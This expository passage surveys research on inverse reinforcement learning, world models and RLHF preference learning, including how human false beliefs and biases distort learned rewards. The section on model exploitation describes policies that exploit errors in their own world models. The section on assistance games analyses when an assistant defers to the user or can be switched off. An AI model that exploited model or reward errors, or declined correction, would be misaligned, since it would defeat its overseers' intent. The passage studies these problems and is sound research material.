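A robot that can practise can also correct its model as it goes. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, present such a method, called MPAIL2. The robot starts with no pretrained networks. The demonstrations contain only what the sensors recorded, without the actions or any rewards. As the robot practises, MPAIL2 trains and uses several networks:

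1. An encoder compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers.
2. A world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The encoder and the world model train together, only on making these predictions accurate.
3. A reward network scores each step from one latent state to the next. Training raises the score of steps from the demonstrations and lowers the score of steps from the robot's own past attempts.
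4. Before each action, a planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts where they lead, adds up the learned rewards and favours the sequences with the highest totals. A separate network estimates the value of whatever comes after the end of a plan.

Keeping the reward out of the encoder's training was important. When Han and colleagues also used the reward and value networks to train the encoder, the latent states collapsed in four of five runs. The reward network then couldn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the robot succeeded less than half as often.

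They tested the method on real robot arms, with three training runs per task and 50 trials for each. Cells with two figures show the success rates at the best and last saved checkpoints.

| Method | Push a block | Pick and place | Put a mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100%, 62% | 82%, 68% | 55%, 35% |
| Without planning | 64%, 34% | 16%, 16% | 4%, 2% |
| Without planning or a world model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
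| Behavioural cloning | 94% | 12% | 34% |

The robot learned to pick and place in under 40 minutes. A reinforcement learning method that also received rewards and the demonstrators' actions never succeeded in the same amount of practice.

The figures for the last checkpoint are fairer than those for the best one, because Han and colleagues chose the best checkpoint afterwards by counting successes, which requires someone who can recognise a success. At the last checkpoint, MPAIL2 did worse than behavioural cloning at pushing a block but still far better at picking and placing.

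In adversarial IRL, planning helps mainly because the reward keeps changing. A policy network takes time to adapt to a new reward, but a planner can use it immediately. Early in training, the planner succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy alone. Once the reward had settled, the policy did better than the planner.

Starting with networks trained on one task also helped the robot learn another. After learning to place an object in one direction, it reached 94% in the opposite direction at its best checkpoint, compared with 53% when trained from scratch. At the last checkpoint the difference was only 47% to 43%, and the runs varied widely.

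MPAIL2 assumes that the demonstrator is an optimal expert, so it addresses unstable training but not suboptimal demonstrations. After about ten minutes of practice, the robot learned to retry when it missed a grasp. It was recovering from its own mistakes, though, and the reward was still higher for behaviour that resembled the demonstrations. If the demonstrator had always placed the object slightly off target, the method would not have corrected that.

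### How a policy exploits its model

The machine that pressed "left" forever had the right reward and still failed, because it optimised against an error in its model. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives it a precise definition. If $J_T(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $T$, then the true dynamics $T$ and the model $\hat T$ are exploitable if there are two policies with

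$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi')>J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

In the corridor, walking right beats pressing "left" by 8.1 to 0, but the model puts pressing "left" ahead by 9 to 8.1.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable. Suppose the machine can choose any policy, or at least any small variation on some policy, and the policies' returns vary both in the model and in reality. Then either the model's ranking of the policies matches their real ranking exactly, or it reverses some pair. The proof compares how the modeled and real returns change as the policy changes slightly. Unless the two returns always rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises the modeled return and lowers the real one. Restricting the machine to near-optimal policies does not prevent reversals.

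This sounds worse than it is, because the reversed policies may be almost equally good. A more useful result in the same paper limits the size of a reversal. Let $\delta$ be the model's largest error for any state and action, measured by total variation distance, and let $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ be the effective planning horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model prefers one policy by more than $\epsilon$ while reality prefers the other by more than $\epsilon$, then $\epsilon$ must be smaller than

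$$\frac{H(H-1)}{1/\delta+H-1}.$$

Rearranging the paper's formula for the longest safe horizon gives a limit on the error in predicted returns. With a model error $\delta$ of 1%, the limit is 0.83 when $\gamma=0.9$ and returns can reach 10, and 49.7 when $\gamma=0.99$ and returns can reach 100. The paper also gives a simpler rule of thumb, in which the limit grows as $100\delta$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $10{,}000\delta$ for $\gamma=0.99$. The exact limit cannot be improved without further assumptions, although most models will do better than the worst case. An agent with an unreliable model should therefore plan less far ahead, but it may then miss rewards that take a long time to reach.

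### Asking people what looks real

More data from the situations where a world model is wrong would correct it, but collecting that data can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses human judgement instead. People can often see that a simulated event is impossible, even when they could not demonstrate the right behaviour.

In one example, a model of a maze produces two routes to the goal, one that takes seven steps and one that takes three by passing through a wall. Someone asked which route does the task better may well choose the short one, which would reinforce the error, but will choose the long one if asked which is more realistic.

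RENEW trains on answers to the question about realism. It uses the same formula as T-REX, but replaces a trajectory's predicted return with the logarithm of its probability under the model:

$$ \ell(\tau)=\sum_t\log\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Each answer contains little information about the dynamics. Learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. Repairing an existing model took far fewer, because RENEW starts its simulated trajectories in the states where the model is most uncertain. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons started this way raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting points were chosen evenly. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, comparisons from evenly chosen starting points made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

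These scores measure prediction accuracy, but a planner's search can still favour plans that rely on the remaining errors. In a deterministic maze, a single wrong prediction means $\delta=1$, so the limit on reversals gives almost no protection. The comparisons for learning from scratch came from a program with access to the true dynamics, so that test involved no human judgement.

People are surely good at noticing when someone walks through a wall. They are less reliable at judging subtler physics, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues do not propose relying on them for that. A demonstrator, however, has to act on their own beliefs about physics, even if those beliefs are wrong.

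### Sensible actions that look like strange goals

A wrong world model can reverse the true ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, in every such case, some other reward function would produce the wrong order even with a perfect model. An observer who sees only the choice between the two policies therefore can't tell a false belief from a different goal. An IRL method that assumes accurate beliefs has to attribute the whole difference to the goal. Simulations by Hong and colleagues and theorems by Skalse and Abate showed that this can distort the inferred reward, sometimes badly.

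In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether people's beliefs about the dynamics affect the feedback they give. They asked 211 people, nearly all of them students, to help plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid falling into holes. They told some people, chosen at random, that the ground was stable and the others that it was slippery near the edges. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf move.

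People gave feedback in three ways: they chose between two routes, dragged parts of a route to correct it, or blocked a route so that the elf had to plan again. Those who believed the edges were dangerous steered the elf away from them. The part of this effect explained by people's stated beliefs was about 0.6 standard deviations with pictures of grass and 0.3 with pictures of ice. It did not differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so switching between them would not solve the problem. The instructions also had an effect that stated beliefs did not explain, perhaps because some people did what they thought was expected of them. A learner that correctly modelled the ground as stable would have concluded that the cautious group preferred longer routes.

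### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

An observer who knows what a person wants can infer the person's beliefs from their mistakes. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine first estimate a person's beliefs about the dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then use those beliefs to interpret the person's actions when the reward is unknown.

The method assumes that the person acts almost optimally given their beliefs. For each known task $i$, with reward $R_i$, the values behind the person's actions should satisfy

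$$Q_i(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T_\phi(s'\mid s,a)\big(R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big),$$

where $T_\phi$ is the dynamics the person believes in and $V_i(s')$ is the value of the next state, which follows from $Q_i$. Training looks for beliefs and values that make the person's recorded actions probable, with a penalty for violating this equation. The beliefs have to be the same in every task.

One task is not enough to work out what a person believes the buttons do. If the only task is to reach cell 3, the observer can explain anything the person does by supposing that they expected each press to take them straight there. If the person sometimes has to reach cell 1 instead, the same beliefs have to explain their attempts at both tasks, which rules out many absurd beliefs. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that the person expects each button to do what one of the buttons really does. This helped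 when the person's beliefs were close to the truth.

In a simulated grid, standard IRL failed to learn the reward of demonstrators with false beliefs. It succeeded when Reddy and colleagues first estimated those beliefs and then supplied them to the algorithm. Estimating the reward and the beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. People crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The dynamics that best explained their play had a slower game speed than the real game. Reddy and colleagues used these dynamics to build an assistant that infers where the player expects the craft to go next and chooses the action that takes it there in the real game. With the assistant, people landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions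 were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is good evidence that the estimated dynamics were useful, but weaker evidence that they matched what people believed. Slow reactions could produce much the same play as a belief that the game is slow. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the slower speed alone might have helped. Nobody can check the estimate against a player's real beliefs. The study with people tested only the assistant, not whether the method could recover an unknown reward from human play.

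### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Tasks with known goals are not always available. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer a person's reward and beliefs together from their ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that the person imagines what an ideal robot would do, given their own reward and beliefs, and gives higher ratings to behaviour that matches. If $\hat\pi$ is this imagined policy, the expected rating of a trajectory with $n$ actions is

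$$\text{rating}=\text{highest rating}\times\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

The method starts with a rough guess about the reward and the beliefs and adjusts both to fit the ratings.

Gong and Zhang first tested their method on a 7-by-7 grid with a good corner and a bad one. The simulated rater believed that the "up" and "down" buttons were swapped. Two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were accurate learned roughly the opposite of the true reward, while theirs recovered the right pattern.

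Gong and Zhang also ran a small study with people. A robot had to fetch coffee in the rain, and could carry an umbrella at the risk of spilling the coffee. Half of the participants saw a humanoid robot and half saw a robot on wheels, with 12 usable responses in each group after checks. People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella, although Gong and Zhang had set it to be less likely to. They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet. From the ratings alone, the method inferred both differences in the right direction, while a version that assumed people's beliefs were accurate got the preference backwards. This result is promising, but the test consisted of only two comparisons between small groups, and guessing would have got both right a quarter of the time.

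A person's beliefs are easier to separate from their goals when the person chooses between recordings instead of acting. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid and wrongly thinks the grid is a loop. Of two short clips, the person prefers the one that ends with the robot at the left edge, because they expect it to reappear on the right, near the treasure. A method that assumes the person's beliefs are accurate would infer that the left edge is rewarding.

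Marklund and Van Roy propose that people score a clip of $T$ steps by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V(s_T)$ is how well the person expects things to go after the clip ends. The learner fits both. The false belief then shows up as a high $V$ at the left edge, leaving $r$ unaffected. Two clips that end in the same place have the same $V$, so a choice between them depends on the reward alone.

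This method provably recovers a reward that ranks all possible futures as the person would, even if the person's beliefs are false, provided that the person has one fixed idea of how things continue after any clip and that nothing in a clip changes the future permanently. The proof therefore does not cover someone who sees a vase break and expects it to stay broken. The method works because a clip shows the person what happened, so their beliefs matter only for what comes next, whereas a demonstrator's beliefs affect every action they take.

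### People who forget

False beliefs can also be temporary. Someone who walks back to the hall three times may have forgotten whether they locked the door, but an observer who assumes perfect memory could conclude that they like the hall. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model agents whose memories fade but who act sensibly on what they remember.

Their agent can look at an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, then has to walk to the matching object at one end of the top corridor. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability $\theta$. With perfect memory, the agent looks once and walks straight to the correct end. With $\theta=0.4$, it looks several times before leaving. With $\theta=0.7$, it goes back to check. An agent that forgets immediately guesses without looking.

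These patterns are distinctive enough for an observer to estimate $\theta$ from the agent's actions. The observer simulates agents with different rates of forgetting, tracks what each might remember, and gives more weight to those that would have acted as the real agent did. Within 100 steps the average error was below 0.01, although rates of 0.4 and 0.6 were hard to tell apart at first. An assistant that used these estimates learned to leave agents with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful ones where to go.

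All of these agents were simulated, and the observer knew the maze, the goal and how memories fade. Only the rate of forgetting was unknown. The method therefore infers beliefs from a known goal, whereas IRL usually has to infer the goal.

### What an observer has to know

The demonstrator who stands in cell 1 pressing "left" may like cell 1, or may want to be in cell 3 and think the corridor is a loop. Placing them in cell 2 would separate these explanations, because someone who likes cell 1 would press "left" and someone who wants cell 3 would press "right". But if the observer allows any belief, pressing "right" could also mean that the person likes cell 1 and thinks the buttons in cell 2 are swapped.

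Unrestricted beliefs make almost any goal fit any behaviour. Suppose a reward makes one cell the best and another the worst, and the person believes, in every cell, that the button they press leads to the best cell and the other button leads to the worst. Whatever they do is then optimal given those beliefs. Gong and Zhang argue that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards does not apply once the observer knows how people plan. This example shows that knowing how people plan is still not enough to identify the reward, and Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the ambiguity remains.

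So the observer needs to know how people turn beliefs into actions, and something about either the beliefs or the goals. Tasks whose goals are known can help, if people carry the same beliefs into other tasks. A short list of possible errors also helps. Reddy and colleagues described a player's beliefs about Lunar Lander with at most seven numbers, and Zhu and colleagues described forgetting with one number. Such lists are plausible for a game or a maze, but nobody has one for people's beliefs about their health or careers.

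The observer could instead try to change the demonstrator's belief. Suppose someone shows the demonstrator that the left end of the corridor is a solid wall. A demonstrator who then walks to cell 3 probably wanted to be there all along, while one who stays probably likes cell 1. Gong and Zhang mention telling people about their false beliefs as the simplest remedy. However, people may not accept the correction. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may also keep stopping a robot from doing what would prove them wrong.

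## What follows for inferring human preferences?

A robot that pours coffee needs a reward function that is accurate for that task, and its owner will notice if it isn't. A reward function meant to capture what someone wants in general must meet a much stricter standard, because there is no finished task to check it against.

### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Paul Christiano distinguishes two versions of this aim in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In *narrow value learning*, a machine learns what someone is currently trying to do, such as arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may correct errors the person would recognise, but otherwise it pursues roughly the subgoals they would. In *ambitious value learning*, it learns their long-term preferences well enough to keep pursuing them after the person's death, by means they would never have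 thought of, so the learned reward has to be good enough to optimise without limit.

Nearly all the experiments on learned rewards use narrow tasks, such as reaching a landing site, solving a maze or pushing a block. The theorems about ambiguity, misspecification and transfer apply to these tasks too, but they matter most for ambitious ones, where a machine optimises the learned reward without limit. Such a machine will reach situations unlike any demonstration, where rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ completely. In a narrow task the machine stays closer to the demonstrations, and people can easily supply the assumptions that are missing from the behaviour, such as that a Lunar Lander pilot doesn't want to crash.

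Christiano also points out that people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that there is always a single fact about what they want. Where there is no such fact, no method can recover the person's reward function, however much data it has.

### Showing and choosing

Asking people to compare demonstrations avoids the mistakes they would make performing the task themselves, but it introduces errors when they misjudge which demonstration is better. The crowd workers who compared Enduro games for T-REX picked the better one only 59% of the time.

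Comparisons between pairs of options can also reveal more of a person's preferences than repeated choices from the full set. If someone reliably picks their favourite of five drinks, tea, we learn that they prefer it to the other four. But however often they pick tea, we don't learn whether they prefer coffee to water. A single comparison reveals only one preference, but ten of them, one for each pair, reveal the whole order.

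*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a small simulated environment by measuring how large a set of reward functions remained consistent with each kind of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set when there were five pieces of feedback, but comparisons did when feedback was unlimited. The analysis assumes a teacher who makes no mistakes, which favors demonstrations, because a flawed demonstration adds many false constraints while a wrong comparison adds only one.

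Comparisons are also physically easier than demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people answer questions about a robot's movements and compared their workload with that of 12 others who had guided a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for guiding, but that difference could easily be due to chance, so answering questions may be no less mentally demanding.

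### What reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes

Developers of language models use comparisons on a large scale in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on that reward. The usual assumption is that raters are Boltzmann-rational and follow T-REX's formula, with each reward multiplied by a $\beta$ that is the same for every rater and question. Under this assumption, disagreement is noise around a fixed preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that raters change as they work, and notes that the data rarely include anything that could test it.

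Enough data will average out raters' mistakes if those mistakes are random in the assumed way. Training still produces a reward when raters' choices don't fit that assumption. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that it is the reward whose predicted choices come closest to the raters' actual choices, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result can therefore depend on which pairs the researchers asked raters to compare.

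Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea, each 80% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. If the data contain each pair equally often, the fitted scores are all equal. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of tea with coffee as of each other pair, tea scores highest, water second and coffee lowest. If the extra comparisons are instead between water and tea, water scores highest, even though the person chooses the same way in all three cases.

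Separate comparisons can't capture some preferences. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who judge a decision rule as a whole. For example, someone may want an automated vehicle's rule not to harm one group disproportionately. Whom the rule should spare in one accident then depends on whom it spares in all the others, and a question about a single accident leaves that out. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons can fail to reveal even that the person has such a priority. People may also be torn. Someone forced to choose between sparing their mother and sparing 1,000 strangers may give a nearly arbitrary answer, but the learner records it like any other.

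Optimisation makes such errors worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part that raters happened to favour. In its simple example, the reward predicts well on the training data, but optimising it lowers the share of outputs that people would really accept.

### Giving less weight to biased answers

Many errors of judgement are systematic. In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to stop a reward model from learning such mistakes. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a rater's choice reflects a bias, and that choice then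 gets its own $\beta$:

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\theta-D)\big)},$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to a half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. A choice that looks biased hardly affects the reward.

The main test used questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. The labels were artificial and usually favoured the biased answer. Horter and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the resulting reward and measured how often it gave the least biased answer. Before this training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

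| Biased labels for each correct one | Accuracy, fixed β | Accuracy, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

A fixed $\beta$ gives every label the same weight, so no value of it could have corrected the reward when most labels were wrong. With three biased labels for each correct one, the fitted reward favours the correct answer only if the correct label has more than three times the weight of a biased one. The method therefore depends almost entirely on how well the judge recognises biases. Accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed $\beta$ for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for the four it could barely recognise.

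This is good evidence that a learner can ignore a biased majority if something else identifies the bias. Here, 20 annotated examples of each bias helped to do this by correcting the judge where its verdicts tended to be backwards. The researchers could also look up the least biased answer to each question. Questions of taste have no such answer to look up, and a judge could mistake an unusual preference for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this danger of paternalism, but respond that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented irrationality.

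### What raters think the AI can do

A rater may judge well and still give misleading answers, because what they prefer an AI to do can depend on what they think it can do. Suppose two raters agree that a fast road is worth 1 if a self-driving car handles it well and −1 if the car crashes, and that a slow road is worth 0. The rater who puts the chance of a crash at 10% values the fast road at 0.8 and prefers it. The rater who puts the chance at 60% values it at −0.2 and prefers the slow road.

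Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether such beliefs affect real raters. They recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. After quality checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

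Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed detectably from the control group, and the analysis kept only people's most confident answers. The crash may also have made people more afraid of accidents in general, although their written comments suggest that it lowered their opinion of this car. A standard RLHF method would infer that the crash group cared more about safety.

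Dandekar and colleagues also simulated what happens when a rater is wrong about the AI. The AI had to cross a grid with cliffs and moved at random some of the time. The table gives the AI's average return after training on the rater's preferences.

| Random moves the rater expected | Actual: 0% | Actual: 10% | Actual: 30% | Actual: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
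| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs seem to help, though not reliably. They gave the best result in three of the four columns, but in the fourth, where 10% of moves were random, a rater who expected perfection did better than one with an accurate belief.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the AI's limitations, or showing them its current behaviour between rounds of training. This takes little effort, but someone has to choose what to show, and showing an unrepresentative clip would manipulate the raters instead of informing them. The labels would also reflect what people want from an AI of that ability, so a more capable successor might need new labels.

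### Can an observer detect a bias by watching?

Horter and colleagues' judge knew what the correct answers looked like, but an observer who sees only a person's choices has much less information. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study someone who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs and learns from the results, like a gambler playing several slot machines.

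If a gambler notices only half of their wins on two machines that pay out 80% and 40% of the time, they will behave exactly like an unbiased gambler whose machines pay out 40% and 20% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees neither the payoffs nor what the gambler perceives cannot tell the two gamblers apart, however long they watch. In simulations, the classifiers they trained to find the biased gambler were right 50% of the time.

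A gambler who fails to notice half of all wins still ends up preferring the better machine, so an observer who overlooks this bias still gets the order of the options right. The simulations confirmed that an observer who knew the payoffs could also detect the bias.

Confirmation bias is more harmful. A gambler who is confident in a machine dismisses its losses and so stays confident. In one simulation of 1,000 choices, biased gamblers lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by choosing worse machines. An observer who didn't account for the bias would conclude that they preferred the worse machines.

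Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect a sufficiently strong bias of this kind by secretly making the gambler's favourite machine lose every time. An unbiased gambler soon gives up on it, while a biased one keeps playing. In simulations, the two became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds if the observer also dictated which machine to play during the test, and after 27 if the gambler chose freely. An unbiased gambler averaged 16.1 forced losses in the dictated version and 9.6 in the free one.

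Biechy and colleagues leave open whether confirmation bias could be detected by watching people, without intervention. Intervention can also fail, since forced losses reveal nothing about the gambler who misses half of their wins. No people took part in the experiments. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 consecutive failures would be far too disruptive for real users and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They suggest low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, using counter-evidence that people can verify.

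### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Asking a question is a gentler way to intervene. Merker and colleagues give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee who keeps the mug well away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to their own body. Asking for another demonstration would make the person repeat a task they have already struggled with.

Their robot instead sorts the task's features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the person to choose between two movements, selecting the pair whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. It can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about.

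In simulations, the robot's behaviour after five questions scored 13.0% higher on average than with a standard method of choosing questions. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task where the person had neglected two features. In the study with 12 people, the better starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it most. But the researchers gave participants the goals to pursue and gave the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study tested how well people can convey a known goal rather than whether the robot can discover what they want.

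Directing people's attention also had a drawback. In some simulations, the learned reward improved at first and then got worse, because answers about one feature give no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

Asking users questions also takes time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that weighs what it would gain from an answer against the user's burden of reading the question and replying. This requires a realistic model of the user, which reward learning lacked in the first place.

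### Combining several kinds of evidence

If demonstrations and comparisons fail in different ways, using both might cancel some errors. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. Rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true reward less closely than those learned from comparisons, but were more robust to added noise.

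Averaging the rewards from all six kinds of feedback did as well as the best single kind for a simulated cheetah, but no better than the average kind for a walking robot. The method also needs six sets of feedback and six reward models, and the feedback came from a program that made random errors, not from people.

Real people may make the same error in every kind of evidence they give about their preferences. When Shaheen and colleagues misled people about slippery ground, the effect was much the same whether those people compared routes, corrected them or blocked them. Adding another kind of evidence therefore corrects an error only if the new evidence doesn't share it.

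### Staying uncertain and deferring

A machine could also avoid committing to one reward function. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act together and share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine treats the person's actions as evidence about that function and has a reason to ask, wait or accept correction.

Suppose an assistant has a plan that is worth 10 to its user with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Letting the user decide is worth 6 on average if they always judge correctly, because they would stop a bad plan. If they misjudge with probability $e$, deferring is worth $6-10e$, so it is better than going ahead as long as $e$ is below 40%. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a game of this kind, in which the user can switch the assistant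 off.

An assistant that is certain the plan is good has no reason to defer, even if the assistant is wrong. A bad model of the user can easily produce that certainty. In Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, six days of procrastination were enough to convince an observer that Alice didn't care about her task. Deference is therefore least dependable when the assistant's model of the user is badly wrong, unless the designers require the assistant to defer whatever it believes.

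Handling uncertainty also takes a lot of computation. Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A simulated person working alone completed 70.8% of a house in 200 building actions. With the assistant, they completed 79.8% in 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. This is an impressive result for narrow value learning, though the goal here is a definite arrangement of blocks and a wrong block is easy to see.

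### Stating the assumptions openly

Every remedy so far relies on someone's view of what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues build their view into a list of biases, and Merker and colleagues build theirs into a list of relevant features. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities, in words and structured questions, and using the answers to interpret the comparisons those people make. Others can then see the assumptions and dispute them.

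Another proposal is to let people say that they can't decide. In simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed, because an undecided answer shows that the competing priorities are closely balanced. But people have to be able to put their priorities into words, and the machine must still do something when they are torn. For example, knowing that someone cannot choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers doesn't determine where a vehicle should steer.

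### Will better models of people be enough?

The case for optimism is that a model of people can be useful without being perfect. Hong and colleagues found that the error in a learned reward usually shrank as the model of the demonstrator improved. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with an imperfect imitation of human players, and it still worked with real ones. Psychology can supply better models, and a machine that keeps asking people questions can correct some of its remaining errors.

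The opposing view is that behaviour alone can never be enough to infer preferences, however good the model. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even for an observer who can predict everything a person does, and Christiano argued that predictive accuracy is the wrong target. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows a more modest version of the problem: an observer who knows only that a person's choices become nearly optimal over time generally can't recover that person's full preferences, because the choices may reveal nothing about the rejected options. The paper gets general guarantees by assuming something close to Boltzmann rationality, which it acknowledges is not how people with limited abilities behave.

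Optimists and sceptics agree that better models help, but the sceptics argue that part of any such model has to come from a judgement about what people ought to count as a mistake. For narrow tasks this is a small obstacle, because people mostly agree on that judgement, and the optimists seem to be right. For ambitious value learning, the sceptics have the stronger case, because people disagree about which of their own deepest commitments are errors and nobody has a labelled set of examples to settle the disagreement.

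Christiano responds that narrow value learning may achieve more than it seems to. A machine could help people with goals they clearly have, such as keeping control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and working out what they want. It could also help them deliberate by catching errors they would recognise. It could then treat as good whatever they would endorse after long reflection, so it would never have to infer their ultimate values from their behaviour.

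Having a machine help people deliberate is attractive, but it still requires normative assumptions. The machine will also influence the conclusions people reach, so it must distinguish influences that help them think from those that merely change their minds. It can't do this from a record of what they did before and after.
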